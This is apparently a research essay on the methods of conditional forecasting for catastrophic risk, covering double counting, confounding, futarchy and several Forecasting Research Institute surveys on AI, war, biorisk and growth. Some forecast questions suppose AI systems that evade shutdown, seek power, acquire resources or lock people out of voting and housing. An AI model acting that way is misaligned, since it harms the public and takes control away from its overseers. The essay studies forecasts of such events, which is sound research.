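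Separate risk categories tend to leave out these mixed routes. In the comments on *How bad could a war get?*, a contributor called Arden wrote that they had thought of the risk from conflict as what remained after excluding AI, biological and nuclear weapons, because 80,000 Hours covers those in separate profiles. Arden then suggested that AI used as a weapon should perhaps count under conflict, because the AI profile hardly discusses it. Adding up estimates that use the first definition would miss the wars that AI makes deadlier.

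Samotsvety's list allows one event to count in several categories. An AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This rule excludes no route to catastrophe, but it links the war and AI forecasts by definition. Samotsvety gives 23% for war and 10% for AI. If half of the AI figure consists of AI-powered wars and half of peacetime disasters, the chance of an AI disaster is 22% with a war and 6.5% without one. That gap comes from counting the same deaths in both categories, so it is not evidence about whether war makes loss of control more likely. Some of the group were unsure of the rule, and one asked whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row.

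A safer child question would be about deaths from any cause. Follow-up questions could cover whether the deaths would still have happened without the war, and whether they would have happened without the AI system. This takes more questions, but deaths that the war and the AI system caused together would be recorded that way.

### Which event came first

One of the first question pairs that Metaculus suggested was about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if Chinese GDP did or did not overtake American GDP by 2030. The difference between the two forecasts may not show whether a rising power provokes a war, because a war in 2027 would also count, and that war might be the reason China's economy failed to overtake. Forecasters who thought so would raise their forecast of war for the case in which China stays behind, even if they also believed that overtaking would make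 war more likely.

The estimates from Samotsvety's forecaster show how misleading this can be. The three numbers given for superintelligence and war can be used to calculate the chance of superintelligence with and without war. They imply a 24% chance that both occur (60% of 40%) and a 39% chance of war. The chance of superintelligence is therefore 24 divided by 39, or 62%, if there is a war, and only 26% if there isn't. The forecaster's stated reason for the link was that superintelligence leads to war, but someone who saw only these last two percentages might conclude that war speeds up AI.

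When the outcome is extinction, overlapping periods also distort the estimated probability of catastrophe given no war. If AI kills everyone in 2029, no war can begin in 2030, so that future counts as a catastrophe without war even if a war would otherwise have begun. The earlier the forecaster expects the catastrophe, the more the overlap inflates this probability.

### Conditioning on no other catastrophe

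Survey writers sometimes try to separate the risks by asking when AGI will arrive if no other catastrophe happens first. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, a 2018 forum post, shows that this condition changes the answer unexpectedly.

Its example is Alice, who would expect AGI at a date spread evenly over the next 100 years if nothing else could go wrong, so her median is 50 years. She also thinks that, without AGI, a nuclear war would destroy civilisation at a date spread evenly over the same century. Whichever happens first prevents the other. If she supposes that no nuclear war comes before AGI, she has to give more weight to early dates for AGI, because a future with AGI in year 10 has a 90% chance of avoiding war until then, while a future with AGI in year 90 has only a 10% chance. With *t* as a fraction of the century, the chance that AGI has arrived by *t* becomes 2*t* − *t*², which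 reaches one half at about 29 years. (The post gives the new median as 33 years, but that is the mean.) Her median falls because the condition excludes more of the futures in which AGI comes late, not because she has become more optimistic about AI research.

A commenter on the post illustrates how strange the results can be with a forecaster who expects people to land on another planet in 50 years unless a disaster delays them. The worse the possible disaster, the later the forecaster expects the landing. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the question excludes it, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier.

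Under the post's proposed replacement, Alice imagines a future at random, and if it ends in nuclear war in year 40, she replaces it with another in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe happens before year 40. She repeats this until she reaches a future that ends in AGI, which brings her median back to 50 years. One commenter objected that this is hard to interpret if the causes of AGI and war are connected, for example through the rate of technological progress, and that it would be simpler to ask Alice what she would predict if she ignored war. Another doubted that rewording would change survey results much, since most people probably ignore other catastrophes already. A third thought it was wrong to assume independence, since military needs drove the early development of computers and conflict could speed up AGI too.

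The phrase also makes it harder to estimate how risks combine, because supposing that no war comes before AGI rules out every future in which a war leads to rushed AI development. A question pair on war and AI is meant to examine those futures.

### Cause and association

A question pair cannot isolate the effect of war, however it is worded, because a war is also evidence of whatever led to it. *Great power conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the forces that affect the chance of such a conflict also affect how quickly superintelligence arrives and whether there is an international arms race.

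Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 50% chance. War has a 30% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The forecaster also believes that war would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a quarter at either speed, because it would destroy chip factories:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast AI progress** | 7.5% | 10% |
| **Slow AI progress** | 1.5% | 2% |
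| **Answers to a conditional pair** | 6% | 5.5% |
| **If something imposed war or peace regardless of AI progress** | 4.5% | 6% |

The answers to the pair suggest that war slightly increases the risk of AI catastrophe, although the forecaster thinks war reduces that risk whether AI progress is fast or slow. Three quarters of the wars happen in worlds with fast progress, which are more dangerous, so the 6% risk given war mostly reflects those worlds. Worlds without a war more often have slow progress. In the last row, something unrelated to AI imposes the war or the peace, so each column gives equal weight to fast and slow progress.

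Statisticians write the 6% as P(catastrophe | war) and the 4.5% as P(catastrophe | do(war)), where "do" marks an intervention. Someone who hears that war has broken out, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of catastrophe at 6%, because the war is a sign of fast progress. A government deciding whether to prevent a war should use the 4.5%, because it needs to know what the war itself would change. On this forecaster's beliefs, preventing a war that would otherwise be certain raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1.5 points.

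Pairs are especially prone to this mistake because their writers look for events that are related for any reason. Metaculus recommends pairing events where one causes the other, but also events that are likely to share a cause. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's automated forecasting tool, states that if the two answers are nearly identical, the condition doesn't affect the outcome. The table is a counterexample, because its two answers differ by half a point even though war cuts the risk by a quarter in both kinds of world.

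### The dispute over conditional markets

This problem matters most to people who want to base decisions on bets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which conditional prediction markets guide policy. One market takes bets on the outcome if a policy goes ahead and another on the outcome if it does not, and bets on the option not chosen are cancelled. *Conditional Markets*, an early set of Hanson's slides, showed how traders might bet on war with and without a movement of American troops. Comparing the two prices would help the government decide whether to move them. The slides already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

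Anders_H set out the objection in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an example in which a geopolitical event affects both who wins an American election and the risk of nuclear war. Market prices then make the choice of president appear to change the risk, and a society that relied on these prices would choose wrongly. In 2022, Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, described a similar case from a real market in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Traders gave a nuclear launch that year an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. Dynomight thought the natural reading, that a no-fly zone would raise the risk, was probably correct, since it could lead to clashes with Russian planes. But the prices also fit a second explanation, that the declaration would have revealed NATO's leaders to be more aggressive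 than people had thought, and therefore more likely to take other dangerous steps.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) added an argument about markets whose prices decide which action is taken. In its example, a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the coin is flipped only if the contract's price ends above 50 cents. Otherwise, buyers get their money back. The trader should pay more than 40 cents, because if the price ends high, other people have probably learned that the coin favours heads, and if it ends low, the trader loses nothing.

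This can even make the worse option more expensive. Suppose coin A is known to have a 60% chance of heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price. A trader who expects others to find out which kind of coin B is should pay more for B, because if it always lands tails, the market will flip A and refund the trader. Dynomight also gave a proof that no payout rule makes traders always bid what they believe.

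Hanson replied that the price would settle on whichever version of the conditional probability wins the most bets, and that decisions should use this version. Dynomight asked whether this meant that prices converge on the effect of the action. Hanson took no position on whether decisions need the causal or the evidential version, and said only that traders and decision-makers should use the same one. That doesn't resolve the no-fly zone example, because traders do best by treating the declaration as a clue to the leaders' intentions, which the leaders already know. Another commenter argued that the refund distorts prices mainly for options that look unlikely to win, so the market might still select the best action even if its other prices are wrong.

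For pairs about war and AI, the serious objection is the older one, that a common cause such as fast AI progress distorts the pair whether or not anybody acts on the forecasts. The coin argument depends on the price deciding whether the flip happens, and no government will start or avoid a war because of a Metaculus forecast. That argument could become relevant to pairs about AI policy, such as a pause in training, if governments began to act on the forecasts.

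### Asking about interventions

The cleanest remedy is to randomise the decision. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker promises to roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are cancelled and the decision-maker does as they please, which can include following the market. If it lands on 20, they decide by coin flip and the bets stand. Traders then have to predict what would follow from a random choice, which reveals nothing about leaders' intentions or the speed of AI progress. Dynomight suggested using this method to choose which expensive medical or social experiments to fund, but hoped that NATO would not use it to decide on a no-fly zone. The method also can't be used for questions about a great-power war, because no one can randomise whether one happens.

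Hanson has suggested using conditions that are settled largely by chance, for example with a market that counts only if an election is almost tied, when the winner is close to random. Dynomight replies that a very close result may have effects of its own, such as riots if the loser refuses to accept it. Putting the condition well before the outcome, as in the pair built above, deals with reverse causation but not with hidden common causes. For example, a new owner who hates a company's chief executive might fire them next month and later ruin the company out of spite.

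Forecasters can also hold the suspected common cause fixed. A survey could ask for the chance of catastrophe with and without war, under both fast and slow AI progress. The invented forecaster's answers would then show that war lowers the risk at both speeds. But the survey has to use the speed of AI progress before any war begins. Speed in the years afterwards would reflect the destruction of the chip factories, so holding it fixed would hide the effect the survey is meant to estimate. Dynomight distrusts this method for observational studies in general, because analysts have to control for every common cause without controlling for any consequences.

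Chevalier proposed avoiding the problem by asking forecasters directly how much an action would change an outcome. Nobody could score the answers, because we can't observe the world both with and without the action. Chevalier thought that averaging many people's answers would still help, particularly if the better forecasters got more weight. That may be too hopeful, since those forecasters earned their records by predicting what would happen, and it isn't clear that this skill extends to what would have happened otherwise. The Taiwan market faces the same difficulty. Its creator planned to use a Metaculus forecast of when AGI will arrive as the measure if war came early enough, but one commenter objected that nobody would see the timeline without the war. The forecast might also move before the war, once people expected it. FutureSearch has one tool for conditional questions about how the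 world might turn out and another for forecasting the effects of choices that the user controls.

By specifying how a war begins, a survey could partly separate the war's effect on AI risk from what the war implies about other conditions. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane entered Soviet airspace because of a navigation error, and both sides sent up fighters. 80,000 Hours uses the incident to show how a war could start by accident. A forecaster asked to suppose that a similar error starts a war in 2030 has less reason to infer that AI progress has been fast or that leaders have become reckless. The forecaster might still infer that relations were already bad, because leaders are then more likely to treat an accident as an attack. The survey would therefore also have to specify how tense relations were before the accident, and ask for the risk of AI catastrophe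 at the same level of tension without a war.

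## Studies that vary one condition at a time

Since 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute has worked on at least four studies in which researchers recruited the forecasters and wrote the conditional questions. This avoids some of the problems with combining existing questions on a public site. But the forecasters usually assumed one change at a time, so their answers show more about what would alarm or reassure people than about how two dangers combine.

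### Half a pair on war and AI

In 2023, sceptics and worried participants searched for the cruxes of their disagreement over the study's ultimate question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in 2024, with a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, much of it arguing on a forum and in video calls.

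Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into questions, which each forecaster answered in roughly ten minutes. There were 33 of these quick questions. Forecasters spent about an hour on each of four other questions, some of them developed from quick ones, and wrote fuller rationales for their answers.

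For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely the catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers used these answers and the overall forecast to calculate how likely the catastrophe would be if the crux didn't happen. This method requires one fewer question, but a careless answer about war also distorts the estimate for the case without war. It also rules out Molly's check for a mismatch with the original forecast.

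One of the quick questions comes close to the pair on war and misalignment that forecasting sites seem to lack. It was about whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would officially declare war on each other by 2030 and stay at war for at least a year. The group medians were:

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of such a war** | 11.5% | 2% |
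| **AI catastrophe if it happens** | 40% | 0.20% |
| **AI catastrophe if it doesn't (calculated)** | 18.9% | 0.12% |

The groups nearly agree in relative terms, with war multiplying the risk by about 2.1 for the worried group and 1.7 for the sceptics. In percentage points, war adds 21 for the worried group and 0.08 for the sceptics. War was also the worried group's second most informative crux for 2030. At the median, learning whether war would happen was worth about 2% as much as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. War was one of the few cruxes whose high rank held up when the researchers allowed for chance in a small sample.

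The question covers every way AI might cause the catastrophe, not only misalignment. The medians in each column can also come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other. For example, in the same group's answers to a question labelled "Taiwan-China", the median chance of the event was 30%, and the median risk of catastrophe was 22% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of the event, those two risks average 13.6%, well below the 20% to 25% that the median worried participant gave the catastrophe overall. The 21-point gap for war may therefore not describe any one person's view.

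Ten minutes may also be too little time to make a conditional forecast. One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate by themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Participants answered this as a quick question and as an in-depth one, with almost the same wording. In the quick version, the worried group's median forecasts were 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no, a gap of 8 points. In the in-depth version, they were 25% and 22.8%, a gap of about 2 points.

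Both the quick and in-depth versions also included a crux about AI killing people in two separate, escalating incidents. The worried group's median forecast for the catastrophe, given such incidents, was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the in-depth one. Given no such incidents, it was about 23% in both, so the incidents appeared to raise the risk in the quick version and lower it in the in-depth one. The wording may have changed too, but this reversal is a reason not to rely much on the quick answers, including the one about war.

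The wording also didn't specify whether participants should treat an event as a cause or only as a sign. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated it as a sign of what else would be true in 2030, so the researchers avoid concluding that any of the events would itself be good or bad. In the worried group, some thought a positive finding on the METR question would mean that dangerous AI was closer than expected, while others were reassured that evaluators would be good enough to catch it.

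Forecasters with different expectations may imagine different events when given the same condition. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture an incident that only technically meets the question's criteria.

### Where the 5% comes from

The METR question was the best crux the project found for reducing disagreement. Its headline result, a reduction of about 5%, is for the median pair when the researchers ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant by how much the crux would reduce their disagreement. The two participants in that pair had the aliases Blake and Yael.

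| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast of the catastrophe now** | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| **If evaluators find the capabilities** | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| **If they do not** | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Evidence of danger would push the two further apart. They would converge only if nothing turned up, because Yael would then worry less.

To calculate an expected gap, the researchers combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single probability of 22% for the crux. Weighting the two future gaps by that probability gives about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48, apparently because the researchers applied the 5.35% reduction in their logarithmic measure of disagreement to the original gap of 22.7 points.

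Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, however, Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9%, the same as Yael's initial forecast, so no fall is expected. This must be true if the forecasts are coherent. The expected gap shrinks only because the researchers gave the evidence a lower chance of appearing than Yael did. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, and no answer to it would change which of them is more worried, the expected gap between them in percentage points stays the same, however much the crux matters to them. The small 5% figure is therefore weaker evidence about the importance of near-term events than it first appears.

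The forecasters were not asked to suppose that two cruxes had both come true, and their separate answers don't determine the combined risk. Suppose one forecaster held the worried group's median views, with a 25% chance of the catastrophe overall, an 11.5% chance of war, and a 25% chance that evaluators find the dangerous capabilities. The catastrophe has a 40% chance given war and, in the in-depth version, a 25% chance given the finding. If war and the finding are independent, there is a 2.9% chance that both happen. The chance of the catastrophe in that case could be anywhere from 0% to 100% without contradicting any of the forecaster's answers.

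### From test results to upheaval

In 2025, METR and the institute ran a pilot study with 10 superforecasters and 8 experts. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI, and most had research training in machine learning. Participants estimated how likely it was that, if AI systems matched top human researchers on certain tests by 2027, AI progress would then become at least three times faster. They also estimated how likely extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, would be if progress did speed up that much.

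The pilot measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both increases in computing power and more efficient methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The pilot defined the acceleration as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

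Without any condition, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the condition that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Neither group would have learned much from AI succeeding at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

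The figures support METR's conclusion that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, but only for the case where AI succeeds. Suppose one expert and one superforecaster hold the median views, and each gives success a 30% chance. If AI fails, the expert's forecast must fall to 19.8% and the superforecaster's to 3.7% to stay coherent, which widens the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 16.

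The groups were much further apart on the extreme events. For all four, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained because the superforecasters had started so low.

The written reasons suggest that the two groups imagined different scenarios. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and many doubted that even general intelligence could overcome the physical obstacles to such sudden change.

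Multiplying the probabilities along the chain shows how likely upheaval is after a given test result only if the result affects upheaval only through acceleration. But an acceleration caused by AI systems replacing human researchers might be more disruptive than one caused by spending more on chips, since the same systems could replace people in other jobs. The estimate would need a forecast that supposes both the test result and the acceleration, and METR reports none. The pilot is also too small to support firm conclusions. METR calls its results suggestive and some of its medians fragile, because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

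### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk from large language models (LLMs), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gets closer to measuring an interaction because some of its questions combine two conditions. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

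The experts then considered 13 possible AI capabilities. Their median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The questions about safeguards used a different capability, AI enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which alone raised the median to 1.25%.

The median fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed two safeguards. One was protection for proprietary models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders.

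| | No safeguards supposed | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **No capability supposed** | 0.3% | No published figure |
| **Half of non-experts can make influenza** | 1.25% | 0.4% |

The institute describes asking about safeguards only in worlds where AI has already given non-experts this ability. Nobody can calculate the exact interaction term without a forecast for safeguards in worlds where AI hasn't done so, but the term is negative on the additive scale, meaning safeguards reduce risk more when AI has made the virus easier to produce. Safeguards remove 0.85 points of risk in worlds with the capability and at most 0.3 points in worlds without it, where the total risk is only 0.3 points. If safeguards never make an epidemic more likely, the interaction term must lie between −0.85 and −0.55 points.

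On the ratio scale, the sign of the interaction depends on the missing figure. With the capability, safeguards cut the risk by 68%. If they would cut the 0.3% baseline by less than 68%, the interaction is negative on this scale too, and if by more, it is positive. A smaller percentage seems more likely, because restrictions on language models don't prevent epidemics unrelated to AI, though screening DNA orders could still prevent some of those.

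These calculations assume that the table separates the two conditions more cleanly than it does. The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it includes some chance that the capability arrives and some chance that governments and companies adopt the safeguards. The 1.25% also doesn't assume that the safeguards are absent. A proper test would specify both conditions in all four cells. But a government deciding what to do once AI has the capability can manage with just the bottom row.

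One of the study's hypothetical conditions had already come true when it was published. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who still accepted the median expert's conditional forecast should then have put the annual risk at about 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

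People do not always follow their earlier conditional answers when evidence arrives, and a later project gives limited evidence of how they react to real results. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so it isn't clear which caused the change.

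### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

Conditional forecasts can also separate two reasons for disagreement. People who expect different amounts of economic growth from AI may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure each kind of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

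Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The median economist expected annual economic growth in the late 2040s to be 2.5% overall and 3.5% given rapid progress. The forecasts for the share of American adults working or looking for work in 2050 were 58.3% overall and 55% given rapid progress.

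To find out where the disagreement lay, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts. They then pooled the distributions and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in the five years to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| **Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario** | 78.7% |
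| **Disagreement among economists about growth in a given scenario** | 16.1% |
| **Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur** | 4.9% |
| **Disagreement among economists about which scenario will occur** | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty that individual economists report. Almost all of the disagreement between them is about the effects of AI rather than the speed of progress. Karger and colleagues contrast this with economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI, not economics.

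The 0.3% is so small partly because the economists expected rapid progress to make little difference. Suppose two of them both expect growth of 3.4% if progress is rapid and 2.4% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts are 2.47% and 2.60%, so a large disagreement about AI barely changes their growth forecasts. If they expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, which some technologists regard as possible, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by more than 3 percentage points. The result therefore applies to people with fairly conservative views of AI's effects and can't settle an argument with people who expect explosive growth.

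The method also counts some disagreement about progress as disagreement about effects. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges of uncertainty only overall and for rapid progress. But economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of forecasts ranging from about 17% to 60%. By a rough calculation from the median forecasts, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth within the merged scenario by 0.3 percentage points, which is probably too little to overturn the result.

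A harder problem is that two people who suppose "rapid progress" may imagine different things. One might picture AI that only just meets the description, while the other pictures AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had limited influence. Respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it described.

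### Votes reported as probabilities

This kind of analysis uses each person's scenario probabilities as weights, so it depends on those numbers being probabilities. In late 2025, people disputed whether that was true of an earlier survey by the institute. The institute had also presented slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030 to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group it surveys monthly for three years. It asked them what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute announced that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

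Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario. Similarly, a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

A forecast of the share of panellists who will call progress rapid can equal the forecaster's probability of rapid progress. If all panellists are sure to agree in 2030, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and reports the average vote they expect will answer 23%. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, will give the same answer. A third forecaster might report the most likely vote instead of the average, and would then answer 100% if they thought there was a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

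One of the report's authors at first defended the wording. The question drew on earlier research in which people predict a group's judgment, a method that lets researchers reward good answers when an outcome is hard to define. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. Karger and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match.

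The critics also complained that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no way to predict less. The author replied that the "best match" wording means the slow scenario also covers anything slower. By the same logic, the rapid scenario covers anything faster, so a forecast conditional on rapid progress averages over futures ranging from impressive office software to the explosive growth the economists mostly dismissed.

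### A policy under rapid progress

One part of the economic survey comes close to filling all four cells of a table. Karger and colleagues asked how much six policies would change economic growth and labour force participation, first under respondents' overall expectations and then assuming rapid progress. They told respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy, so the question was about the policy's effects rather than what its adoption would reveal.

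One policy would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for retraining. Adding the median economist's estimate of its effect to the median forecast without any of the policies gives these rates of participation in 2030:

| | No policy | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall expectations** | 61% | 61.5% |
| **Rapid progress** | 60% | 61% |

The interaction term is +0.5 points, because retraining keeps twice as many people in the labour force if progress is rapid. The true contrast should be slightly larger, since the top row includes a 14% chance of rapid progress. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month shows no interaction, because economists expected it to lower participation by 2 points in both cases.

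The retraining result is less certain than the doubling suggests, because it rests on the difference between two small medians. Several economists also wrote that under rapid progress, automation might outpace people's ability to retrain, in which case the policy would help less when more people needed it.

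## Conditional trees and the survey of sixteen scenarios

In early 2024, seven superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction caused by AI under all 16 combinations of four cruxes. Their survey is the closest thing to a direct measurement of interaction for that risk. It was the last step in a study of conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues published that August. Most of the study examined whether interviews with experts lead to more informative forecasting questions than the ones already popular online.

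A conditional tree begins with a forecaster's current probability of an outcome, U. In this study, U was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as the direct or proximate cause. The tree branches on whether a first crux happens, then on whether a second does, and each path ends in a revised probability of U.

### Interviews with 24 people

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They wanted a range of opinions on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But they found the experts through their funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. Only one put it below 1%. The researchers included the three superforecasters partly to represent less worried people.

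Each interview went roughly like this:

1. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining conditional trees, then asked for the interviewee's probability of U.
2. The interviewee thought of events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot.
3. The interviewee picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability for U supposing that it happened.
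4. They repeated this for later dates, by default 2050 and 2070.

Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. The probability of U was, on average, 1.89 times as high on the assumption that one of the chosen events had happened.

By default, an interview followed a single path of increasingly alarming events. Someone who imagines one bad event and then a second never has to consider the second without the first, which is necessary for calculating an interaction. The interviewers also didn't ask how likely each event was, and later regretted it because a crux's VOI depends on that probability. They noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events instead of more likely, less dramatic ones.

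### Turning ideas into questions

A team of writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though the published list marks about 15 as unfinished or too similar to others. Some would be awkward to settle, such as one that resolves yes if the researcher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident by 2030 that an AI system meets his own definition of an advanced, strategically aware planner.

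Writing a precise question could change the original idea. One interviewee imagined AI systems locking many people out of control over their own lives, perhaps by blacklisting them, followed by an inadequate response. The written question omits the response and lists five ways the lockout could happen by 2030. For example, AI systems might keep at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.

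The omission may matter a great deal. Commenting on McCaslin and colleagues' online summary of the study, Will Aldred was surprised that experts thought such an event would make extinction so much more likely, since a warning could also lead governments to take the danger seriously. Avital Morris, a co-author, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may not have expected this kind of warning to provoke a useful response. If the question had kept the inadequate response, forecasters wouldn't have needed to guess whether the response would be adequate.

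### The filter and the main survey

Conditional forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues ranked the questions as they thought the worried experts would. The researchers used these results to choose 11 interview questions, including two picked at random from the bottom half as a check. They then added two popular questions from Metaculus, for a total of 13.

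On questions due to resolve by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the ratings that experts later gave. The experts rated one of the two randomly picked questions, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, second-highest among the near-term questions. The filter may therefore have discarded questions that the experts would have found more useful than the ones it kept.

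In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. They had all taken part in the 2023 project that paired sceptics with worried participants. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions. The average probability of U was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. A later survey of the superforecasters added eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the filter had rejected.

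The first four cruxes below are the ones that the researchers later combined into scenarios:

| Crux | Chance (superforecasters) | Relative risk (superforecasters) | Share of maximum VOI (superforecasters) | Share of maximum VOI (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050** | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| **AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or housing, by 2030** | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
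| **Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power, by 2050** | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| **Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap, by 2030** | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| **No aligned AGI exists by 2070** | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Even the best question for the superforecasters would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. It ranked first despite being one of the two questions the filter had rejected, probably because the filter used the median forecaster and the final ranking used the mean, which one very high score raised. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn against giving them much weight.

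The experts' favourite question was about aligned AGI, meaning a general AI system that reliably does what its makers intend. Assuming there would be no aligned AGI, the experts raised their estimate of extinction risk by half, while the superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably imagined a world with many unaligned systems.

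Experts also expected to learn much less from near-term events than from later ones. Their questions for 2030 scored 0.63% of the maximum on average, compared with 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070. That difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and persisted when any single question or respondent was removed. If the experts' expectations are right, they will be almost as uncertain in 2030 as they were in 2023, which seriously limits the questions' value as early warnings.

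### The comparison with popular questions

The study's main result, based on the superforecasters' ratings, is that among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but this could more easily have been chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

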